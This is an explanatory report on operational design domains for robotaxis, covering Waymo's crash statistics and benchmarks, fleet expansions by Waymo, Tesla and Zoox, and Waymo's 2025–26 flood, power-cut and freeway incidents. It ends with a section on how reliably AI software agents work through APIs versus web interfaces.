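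Setting a separate limit for each parameter can also permit unsafe combinations. It may be safe to drive at 45 mph on a dry street and at 25 mph in 4 mm of rain per hour, but the invented ODD allows 45 mph in that rain. Experts can often give a sensible range for each parameter, but Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts find it almost impossible to define in advance how some parameters interact.

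Christensen and colleagues instead draw the boundary from data. Each recorded situation that belongs in the ODD gets a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at that situation and falls toward 0 for less similar ones. If $\alpha_i(x)$ is the value that the function around record $i$ gives to a new situation $x$, the overall affinity of $x$ to the ODD is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

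If two recorded drives give a new situation affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, its combined affinity is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. With a threshold of 0.7, the situation counts as inside the ODD, although neither drive alone would have been enough. Where engineers have marked a situation as outside, the method shrinks the functions around nearby records until the affinity there is safely below the threshold. The ODD can therefore exclude high speed in heavy rain while still including each separately. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation problem, so it is not yet known how well it would work for city driving.

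The method merges nearly identical records, so a condition that a fleet met ten thousand times affects the boundary no more than one it met once. An affinity of 0.8 therefore does not mean an 80% probability.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, adds the frequencies missing from these domains. His example is a program that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Both testers worked correctly, but neither used the actual ratio in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, which gives the 90.7% accuracy a German customer should expect.

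Wiesbrock therefore attaches a probability to each category in the operational design domain. Engineers state how common each condition is and how some depend on others, as temperature depends on the season, and software calculates the probabilities of the combinations. The engineers can then choose test cases in realistic proportions, or reweight the results of tests they have already done. Wiesbrock demonstrates this with automatic trains. The method still needs somebody to name the categories, so it can't measure the total probability of hazards nobody has thought of. A representative sample will also contain almost no examples of a condition that comes up once in a million trips, so engineers would have to test that condition separately.

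### Waymo's crashes

A company can use the same kind of reweighting to compare its robotaxis with human drivers, since a fleet that works mostly in busy districts encounters more hazards per mile than the average car in the county. Waymo has published the most detailed such comparison. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data. The company compares its crashes on ordinary streets with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash involving contact with a moving or stopped Waymo car, whoever was at fault, but leaves out cars in valid parking spaces.

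The counts below follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo published. Waymo uses an exact Poisson method to calculate 95% intervals for its crash rates. The last column applies the same method to the counts and treats the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
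| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. However, the first row is based on only three crashes, and Waymo does not report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. The evidence is therefore much stronger for ordinary injuries than for the rarest and worst outcomes.

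Crashes between vehicles at intersections account for nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo had 15 of them, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell from an expected 93 to 7, and those with cyclists from 65 to 9. Rear-end injury crashes fell by a much smaller proportion, from an expected 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Some of these may be beyond the software's control, since a car can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it.

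| Area | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two such crashes in 8.6 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none, so the Atlanta figure is weak evidence. In Los Angeles, the expected number was about ten, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

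### Matching human drivers to the same streets

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It divides each area into small cells and weights each cell by the miles Waymo drove there. If half of Waymo's miles in a county are downtown, downtown gets half the weight in that county's benchmark.

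Waymo compares its fleet with human drivers by counting crashed vehicles per mile, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average and usually only one of them is a Waymo. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first number makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

Police never hear about many crashes of human-driven vehicles, while robotaxi operators have to report even minor crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human benchmark to match. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

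In a post about its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) said a fair comparison has to account for road type, traffic, weather and hours of operation. Its present method accounts for road type and location but not time of day, because official mileage is available only as yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than other cars, as seems likely for a taxi service, this omission makes them look worse than they should.

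The benchmark probably favours Waymo because its human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted people, and many drive old cars. This is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo makes a city's streets safer, but it is less useful to a passenger who would otherwise take a taxi with a sober professional driver. Waymo says there is no public crash and mileage data for such drivers.

The comparison leaves out any crash in which nothing touched a Waymo car. If a Waymo car stops abruptly and two other vehicles collide as they swerve around it, the police data would not include the stopped car, so Waymo doesn't count the crash either. This is consistent, but it omits one kind of harm an overcautious robot might cause.

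Waymo's researchers developed most of this method. Kusano and colleagues published peer-reviewed comparisons in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, at 7.1 million miles in 2024 and at 56.7 million in 2025, and Waymo has since applied the method to newer data. The closest thing to an outside check is a pair of liability claims studies that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference. This evidence is useful because claims don't depend on police reports, but Waymo employees were among the researchers.

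Anyone can also download the list of Waymo's crashes and look them up in NHTSA's records. The L.A. Times went through those records and found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025. About 80% of Waymo's crashes there in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious one. Waymo's driving could have become safer even as its crashes tripled, if its cars drove more than three times as far. The newspaper confirmed the crash counts independently but relied on Waymo for the crash rate.

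### Restriction or driving skill

A low crash rate inside an operational design domain (ODD) can come from good driving, from limits that keep out the hard cases, or from both. Because Waymo compares its cars with people driving on the same streets, its 82% figure mostly measures how well the cars drive there and doesn't measure how much the restriction helped. Measuring that would require knowing how often the cars would crash outside their ODD without a human driver, and no responsible company would run that test.

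Suppose that a car has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary conditions and 10 in snow, and that snow accounts for 5% of the miles people drive in a city. If the car drove in all weather, it would have $0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 10$, or about 1.2 crashes per million miles. Parking it whenever it snowed would cut that rate by 40%, to 0.7. If the car were as safe in snow as in ordinary conditions, parking it would not lower the rate, but the company would still publish the same 0.7.

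Avoiding bad weather can explain only a little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. Suppose people drive 5% of their miles in storms and crash three times as often in them, while Waymo's cars stay parked. Removing the storms from the human benchmark would lower it from 3.77 to 3.43 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 80% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

The differences between cities also suggest that Waymo's low rate doesn't come mainly from easy streets. According to the benchmark, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's rate is only about 20% higher in San Francisco. Some of the difference in human rates may come from how readily people report crashes to the police. Crashes that deploy an airbag should be less sensitive to reporting, and they show a similar pattern. Human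 drivers have 1.32 of them per million miles in Phoenix and 2.77 in Atlanta, while Waymo has 0.30 and 0.23.

The "driver" in Waymo's crash record includes people as well as software. In unusual situations, the cars can request information about their surroundings from remote staff. This help is part of the service passengers use, but it may prevent some software failures, which makes the record weaker evidence of what the software could do alone.

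### What happens when the limits widen

Expanding a robotaxi's service area partly tests whether restrictions are the main reason for a low crash rate, because the car then drives on streets that its ODD or service map used to exclude. If they are, the rate should rise as the area grows. According to the L.A. Times, Waymo reports that its crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023, while it expanded from a few cities to 15.

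A fleet's crash rate can fall without any improvement in its driving if it expands to easier streets. For example, if a fleet drives 10 million miles downtown with one injury crash per million, then adds 10 million suburban miles at half that rate, its overall rate drops by 25%. Comparing Waymo with human drivers on the same streets largely removes this problem, because the human benchmark would drop too.

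| Million miles covered | Fewer serious-injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| 220 (to March 2026) | 94% | 82% | 82% |
| 271 (to June 2026) | 95% | 82% | 82% |

The first row comes from an earlier update by Waymo and the second from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), which quotes the company. The second update added Atlanta to the comparison. Waymo had added detailed figures for Austin in late 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo's advantage over human drivers stayed about the same while its mileage grew by 60%.

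Because each row includes all earlier miles, the total reductions could hide a moderate recent decline, but not a large one. If injury crashes had been reduced by only 70% over the latest 51 million miles, the total reduction would have fallen to about 80%.

An older snapshot suggests that the cars improved before then. In an example, Waymo gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting these from the current totals leaves about 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million, about half the earlier rate. The true improvement may be smaller because Waymo sometimes revises its methods and its mix of cities has changed.

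These expansions mostly added city streets. Freeways and snowstorms change the driving task far more, but Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The company opened in Denver in 2026 and says its newest vehicle, the Ojai, handles extreme weather better, but Denver isn't yet in the published comparison. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company paused freeway driving everywhere, according to the L.A. Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

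Companies are also likely to open districts where their tests went well and to postpone those where the cars performed poorly. The districts in the record are therefore a favourable sample, and the results may not carry over to districts that have not yet opened.

### Waymo, Tesla and Zoox in late 2026

Waymo tends to open a city in stages. In September, it began admitting people who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). From 14 October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Two weeks later, the company announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). The Bay Area zone then covered 350 square miles (KALW, *Waymo expands service in South Bay*,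 2026), and San Diego's grew by 80% (The Korea Daily, *Waymo San Diego*, 2026).

Tesla has sometimes expanded its service areas much faster than its fleet. When it more than doubled its Austin area earlier in the year, only about 20 driverless cars were active there, Infobae reports. In October, it had 34 cars for its enlarged Houston zone, according to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026). That zone covers about 250 square miles, or roughly seven square miles per car. A small fleet in a large area produces little evidence about most of the streets there.

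The fleet then grew quickly to 1,303 vehicles in Texas by mid-November, nearly as many as Waymo had, and Tesla ran around the clock in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people still supervised the cars. Tesla introduced its two-seat Cybercab more gradually, first in limited parts of Austin in September and then in Dallas in November. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* treats the expansion as confirmation that the software can transfer to new places. The Dallas launch shows that Tesla was confident enough to try, but only the crash record there can show whether the transfer worked.

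Tesla reported 380,000 miles without supervision in late July and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). A fleet that crashed at the human rate in Waymo's areas would have about a one-in-five chance of driving a million miles without an airbag crash, so a clean record over that distance would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers. In December, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles but didn't make clear whether this included miles with a human supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). If it did, the supervisors deserve some of the credit for avoided crashes.

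Zoox limits who can ride as well as where. It began in Las Vegas with free rides to a few destinations along the Strip. In March 2026, it had about 100 vehicles, had driven nearly 2 million miles, and planned to quadruple its service area in San Francisco, according to L.A. Times' *Zoox robotaxis to roam in more San Francisco neighborhoods*. It has since extended the service to most of the city, but only people from its waiting list can use the new parts, according to World Journal's *自駕計程車Zoox舊金山服務範圍 擴及西區、灣景、Stern Grove*. When it started in Santa Monica in November, its first passengers were employees and their friends and families. Restricting passengers keeps the number of trips small while the company learns about the streets, though it doesn't make the streets any easier to drive. Employees may also be more patient when a car gets stuck.

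Zoox started charging fares in Las Vegas in August, after NHTSA allowed it to use vehicles without human controls commercially, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). The service now runs from 6 a.m. to 3 a.m., according to KTNV's *Zoox robotaxis expand into downtown Las Vegas and the Arts District*. The three-hour gap might be a safety limit, or it might be the quietest time to charge and clean the cars. Human drivers would have had about three airbag crashes and caused fewer than one serious injury over Zoox's first 2 million miles, so its small fleet would need to drive much farther before its crash rate could show whether its caution reduces crashes.

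## Incidents inside the permitted area

Waymo's crash rate is averaged over hundreds of millions of mostly uneventful miles, so it shows little about the few days when a storm or a power cut affects dozens of cars at once. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble with floods, dark traffic lights and roadworks on roads the company had approved for them. Reports of these incidents help explain how conditions on a familiar street can come to differ from those engineers tested.

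### Floods from San Antonio to San Francisco

Waymo started driving in San Antonio in February 2026. On 20 April, 4.42 inches of rain fell at the city's airport, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). An empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. Waymo paused its service in the city.

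In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that the car was on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and carried on, so the mistake was in its response. The report describes the defect as a tendency to slow without stopping for such water on faster roads. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank. The software may have underestimated the depth, or it may have treated a sudden stop on a fast road as the greater danger, and engineers would fix those two faults differently.

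The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. None had to be taken to a garage, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and could apply the new limits remotely. This interim remedy reduced how often the cars would have to judge water, but didn't improve their ability to do so, while Waymo worked on a permanent remedy.

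The limits did not prevent further incidents in Atlanta a month later. On 20 May, a local reporter's Waymo drove through several flooded roads and then left her stranded, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Video from the same storms showed a Waymo stalled in water that nearly reached its headlights. The flooding came before any official weather warning, so pausing service in response to a warning would have been too late. Waymo had done this successfully in San Francisco the previous December, pausing service early one morning after a flash flood alert.

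Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, partly because forecasters expected more rain. By October the company said it had fixed the flooding problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

On 18 November, downtown San Francisco got 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had watched the storm for hours and had already taken some cars off the road. Waymo stopped the service shortly after 11 a.m., but the mayor said at least five cars had got stuck on flooded streets. One passenger waited at a flooded junction for half an hour before Waymo's staff remotely moved the car to the right-hand lane. Service resumed the next day.

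The car in San Antonio failed to stop when it should have, while some cars in San Francisco stopped where they blocked traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes them as apparently unable or unwilling to drive through the water. Engineers can make one of these mistakes rarer, but doing so makes the other more likely. If the software stops the car for any water that looks deeper than 10 cm, the car will rarely end up in a creek, but it will also stop at large puddles that everyone else drives through. If the limit is 30 cm, the car will block fewer streets, but an error in estimating the depth becomes more dangerous.

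Waymo acted earlier for the next storm. It paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of talks with the city about the forecast, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). It did not give a restart time. This is probably the most reliable of the measures Waymo tried, because a parked fleet cannot block a flooded junction, but it leaves customers without rides unnecessarily if the forecast is wrong. In a hypothetical city where floods are forecast on 20 days a year and happen on two of them, pausing on all 20 days would keep the cars out of both floods but give up 18 days on which they could have worked.

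All these streets were inside Waymo's service area before, during and after the storms, so the geofence could not keep the cars out of the water. A weather limit in the operational design domain (ODD) can do so, but only if a person or a system detects the change in conditions early enough and the car then responds correctly.

### Dark traffic lights and a shared driver

In December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation cut power to more than 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights in much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but many stayed where they were, as they do when their software can't work out how to proceed.

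GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, for a total of at least 53 hours. Six cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, it normally sends a request for help to remote staff, but too many requests arrived at once. People had to move about 60 cars manually.

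The power cut was a common-cause failure, which can be impossible to detect from an average. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each one stalls, on average, on one day in 1,000. If the stalls are independent, the city has about one stalled car a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. If every stall instead comes from a power cut that stops the whole fleet, the average per car is the same, but the city has no stalled cars on 999 days out of 1,000 and 1,000 stalled cars on the other day.

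The cars also relied on the same remote workers for backup. Three workers who each need five minutes per request can handle 36 requests an hour, which may be plenty on a normal day. But if 600 cars request help at once, the last one waits almost 17 hours. Koopman's question was about this combination of a power cut and a single remote support team.

Human drivers faced the same dark traffic lights, and some surely hesitated or drove badly. But each driver decided separately and could move without an answer from a call centre. If one driver froze, the driver behind might go around.

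In a second mass stoppage, in April 2026, at least a hundred of Baidu's self-driving taxis stopped abruptly in traffic in one Chinese city. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions it in one sentence and gives no cause. The cars probably shared a software, network or power problem, since so many are unlikely to have stopped by coincidence. In San Francisco the trigger was in the streets, and an operator could have kept cars away from the dark junctions. If the trigger in China was in Baidu's systems, restricting where the cars drove would not have prevented the stoppage.

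A fleet can also share a fault without any outside event. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. It traces the problem to software releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November. Some human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but a new version of Waymo's software can introduce the same fault in thousands of cars overnight. According to the filing, no collisions resulted.

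A repair can reach every car in a robotaxi fleet quickly, while no city can retrain all its human drivers in a day. But the repair may not work. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school bus update had failed. Most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the update was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

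### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. Freeways normally have no pedestrians or traffic lights, so they are in some ways more structured than city streets, but roadworks remove much of that structure, sometimes for a single night. The cars rely partly on detailed maps made in advance, and a row of cones can make a map wrong within minutes.

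| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered closed roads or lanes | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Temporary freeway limits |
| 18 May | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway pause, then a software update in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrower limits from 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | More limits, then withdrawal from all freeways |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and the others from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese article about Waymo's later recall.

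In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs that closed the ramps to planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo's filing gives two reasons, one or both of which may apply to a given car. The software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The second reason would apply to a car that swerves away from a slow truck and through a gap in the cones. Better cone detection alone would not stop that car, because it might recognize the cones and still drive through the gap.

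The June update therefore changed both recognition and priorities, and made the cars slow down whenever they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo reported that it started returning to freeways on 25 June and that every driverless car had the new software four days later.

After eight more cars entered closed lanes, Waymo narrowed its freeway limits on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closures. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that road crews had marked with cones. Waymo could exclude a planned closure if it knew the correct time and place, but a late change or a moved cone might not appear in any schedule. A ban on all freeways is much easier to enforce than a ban on freeways with closures, because the car can follow a complete ban with an ordinary map.

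California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed the simpler limit on 11 November and announced it six days later. The order covers Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the department had found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. He also cited a Waymo that appeared to try to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

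The order has no fixed end date. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV will then review the evidence. The company also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a recall for 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes, and a day later it said it was still working on the remedy.

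### Isolated incidents or a pattern

Waymo described the freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Koopman sees a more general weakness. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports his view, given to The Verge, that Waymo's cars have struggled with subtle details, such as the gap between two cones, since the company moved to "end-to-end" AI. Such a system learns to drive from examples instead of following engineers' rules, and a familiar object in an unusual context can mislead it.

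Waymo's description has some merit if it refers to frequency. The fleet gives about 500,000 paid rides a week, according to GSMinfo, so the 11 closed-lane entries between 1 October and 9 November are about one per 260,000 rides. The rate per freeway ride must be higher, since many rides never use a freeway. Even so, a problem this rare could easily go undetected in a long test programme.

The dates fit Koopman's view better. Five cars made the mistake in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May, and three on 9 November. Those three days account for 15 of the 24 entries in the table. Independent errors, like those of separate human drivers, would probably have been more spread out. More likely, some closures confused the shared software and several cars came across them. But confusing signs can also mislead several human drivers in one night, so the clusters alone do not prove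 a software weakness.

It is less certain that end-to-end learning is to blame. Waymo mentions failures of recognition and priority in its June filing, and a program with hand-written rules can have both. Waymo could test Koopman's explanation by comparing how its older and newer software handle recordings of the same closures.

Another of Waymo's November recalls concerns a mistake similar to Koopman's example of the construction worker with a stop sign. In May, a Waymo recognized the signal of a police officer directing traffic at a junction and stopped. Once passing vehicles hid the officer from view, the car no longer obeyed the signal. It set off without permission when the road ahead cleared and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and says it knows of no other collision from this fault.

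An ODD could exclude junctions where police direct traffic, but the police may arrive after the car has planned its route. The car would then have to recognize the officer to know it should avoid the junction, and it would still need a safe way to leave.

### Few injuries, but other kinds of harm

These incidents caused very few known injuries. The car in Salado Creek was empty, and Waymo says the 11 closed-lane entries of October and November led to no collisions. The Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal records found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo vehicles cause no injuries. The incidents described here don't overturn the evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers do.

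The freeway incidents add little to that evidence in either direction, because Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways. There were also only eleven entries, none of which led to a collision. If the entries were independent, that record would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of almost one in four. A collision with a road worker at freeway speed would probably be fatal, so the DMV had good reason to act before one happened.

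Speed also makes it harder for a car to get out of trouble. At 30 km/h, a car covers about 80 metres while it waits ten seconds for advice from a remote worker. At 100 km/h, it covers about 280 metres, which could take it past a whole road crew. Stopping in a live lane isn't safe either, because the drivers behind may not react in time. In May, a Waymo sped through Bay Area roadworks with police in pursuit. Its passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that he thought he was going to die (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The car eventually left the freeway and nobody crashed, so an injury count would not include the ride.

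Waymo's crash comparison also leaves out harm from blocked roads when no vehicle touches another. During the San Francisco power cut, one Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the burning substation by several minutes. GSMinfo does not report whether a patient suffered as a result. Dispatchers also spent nearly three hours on 31 calls to Waymo that day, when emergency calls were up 40%.

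When a car leaves its ODD, the standard response is a safe stop, because a stationary car is usually less dangerous to its passengers than one that keeps driving outside its ODD. This works well when one car stops on a quiet street with room to pass, but badly when dozens of cars stop in junctions during an emergency. A company that tests each car only in isolation may count both outcomes as successes.

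### Reducing the domain as a quick repair

Waymo applied its first flood restrictions within hours of the San Antonio incident, but the June freeway software took six weeks to reach the whole driverless fleet after the Bay Area incidents and then proved inadequate. Engineers can often reduce an ODD before they understand a fault, because they only need to know roughly where or when it happens. This is probably the greatest practical advantage of having an ODD.

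Regulators can use the same method. In June 2025, San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department supported a proposed California rule that would let the DMV modify a company's permit over problems that may not justify suspending it (SFMTA, 2025). The freeway order was a modification of this kind, and it let Waymo's cars keep working on ordinary streets, where the evidence for their safety is much stronger.

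Shrinking the permitted area makes rides slower and more expensive for customers. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out that losing freeways could change routes, lengthen rides and make Waymo less competitive with Uber and Lyft on price. For example, a 15-mile freeway trip at 50 mph takes 18 minutes. If the car has to drive 17 miles on city streets at 20 mph instead, the trip takes 51 minutes, and the car can make only about a third as many such trips in a day. The city route also has more junctions and pedestrians, so new risks may replace some of those the restriction removes.

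Cities increasingly want to set the boundaries themselves. San Francisco now uses geofences to keep robotaxis away from large events. New California rules let emergency officials send a company an electronic request to clear an area, and the fleet then has two minutes to start leaving or avoiding it, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies must also respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. A request like this could have kept more cars from driving into the dark part of San Francisco in December 2025. It would have helped less with the cars already stuck there, because they could not leave until someone got them moving.

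## Experiments on AI agents with APIs, screens and live websites

Unlike a robotaxi, an AI agent that uses software works in an environment that programmers designed, often for other programs to use. If structure reduces rare failures, software agents should start with an advantage over robots. Since 2024, researchers have tested parts of this idea by giving the same model different ways to access the software.

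### What software offers by default

A checkbox is either ticked or not, whereas a cup can stand anywhere on a table at any angle. An API also specifies what kind of value each command takes, so a server can reject a meeting on 31 February before changing anything. In Kirsh's terms, the API limits the links in the task's graph to a documented list.

Servers also return error messages, which an agent can use to correct itself, whereas a robot arm gets no such message when it puts a cup too near the edge of a shelf. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to order an iPad through the API of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT requests. Its first attempts contained badly quoted text and went to addresses that did not exist. Error messages revealed both problems, so the agent moved the text to a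 file, tried other addresses and completed the order. Across the ServiceNow tasks, such errors were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones, which suggests that the agent usually recovered from them.

Software is also easy to copy and reset. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test system that runs ten desktop applications in containers, isolated environments that start in the same state every time. The system restores the application's saved files before each task. It detects success from inside the program, for instance when a debugger stops at the right line, so nobody has to judge a screenshot. With 100 such copies and a five-minute task, a developer could run 3,000 trials in two and a half hours. One robot arm would need more than ten days of continuous running for the same number of trials, and somebody would have to put the objects back each time.

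With these advantages, a conventional script that copies each day's orders from a shop's system into its accounts may run for years, much like a welding robot at its fixture. People use AI agents for requests that nobody has written a script for, and those requests bring back some of the variety.

Software can also have a very large number of discrete states. A settings page with 40 independent checkboxes has $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. Software also often lacks the tolerance that a chamfer provides. A pin that is half a millimetre off still slides into its hole, but a room number with one wrong digit refers to a different room. If that room exists, the booking system will accept the number, because typed commands reject only malformed values.

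### One meeting, booked two ways

Suppose someone asks an agent to book half an hour with Priya next Tuesday afternoon. Through a calendar API, the agent might need four calls to look up Priya's address, get her busy times, create the event and read it back to check it. On the calendar's web page, it has to log in, move to the right week, look for a gap, open a form, fill in several fields, save, and perhaps answer a question about sending invitations. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) makes the general point that one function call can replace a series of menus, clicks and typed entries.

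| Step | What can go wrong with the API | What can go wrong on the web page |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | The agent's key has expired or does not allow changes | A login prompt, cookie notice or security code blocks the page |
| Find Priya | The search returns two people with that name | The form fills in the wrong Priya after a few letters |
| Find a free time | Her calendar is private, so her list of busy times is empty | The agent looks at the wrong week, or a meeting is below the visible part of the page |
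| Create the event | The connection drops after the server saves the event, and a second try books it twice | The agent misses the button or leaves the question about invitations open |
| Check the result | The agent confirms that the event exists but not that the time zone is right | The page shows an event that it has not saved yet |

API designers can prevent some of these errors. For example, if the agent attaches its own ID to the event, the server can recognize a second try and ignore it. The web page may also help by showing that Priya is on leave or adding the company's usual video link, while an agent that uses the API has to know to ask for both.

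Suppose, for illustration, that each API call and each action on a web page succeeds 99.5% of the time. A task then succeeds 98% of the time if it takes four API calls, and 93% of the time if it takes 15 page actions. If the agent also misunderstands 3% of requests, choosing the wrong person or date, these rates fall to 95% and 90%. Misunderstood requests then cause most of the failures with the API, and a better API would not prevent them.

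### Early experiments with purpose-built commands

*SWE-agent* (2024) gave a language model commands designed for fixing bugs, which helped it find and edit the relevant lines and write and run tests. In the paper's experiments, the same model fixed more bugs with these commands than with a plain shell, the standard text interface for running programs.

Later developers have partly reversed this approach. *SWE-MILE* (2026) lists several designs, including mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a plain shell. A newer model may need less help because it can combine ordinary commands. Another design, Agentless, fixes the order of work instead of the commands. The model has to locate the bug, repair it and then test the repair. Agentless also produced competitive results.

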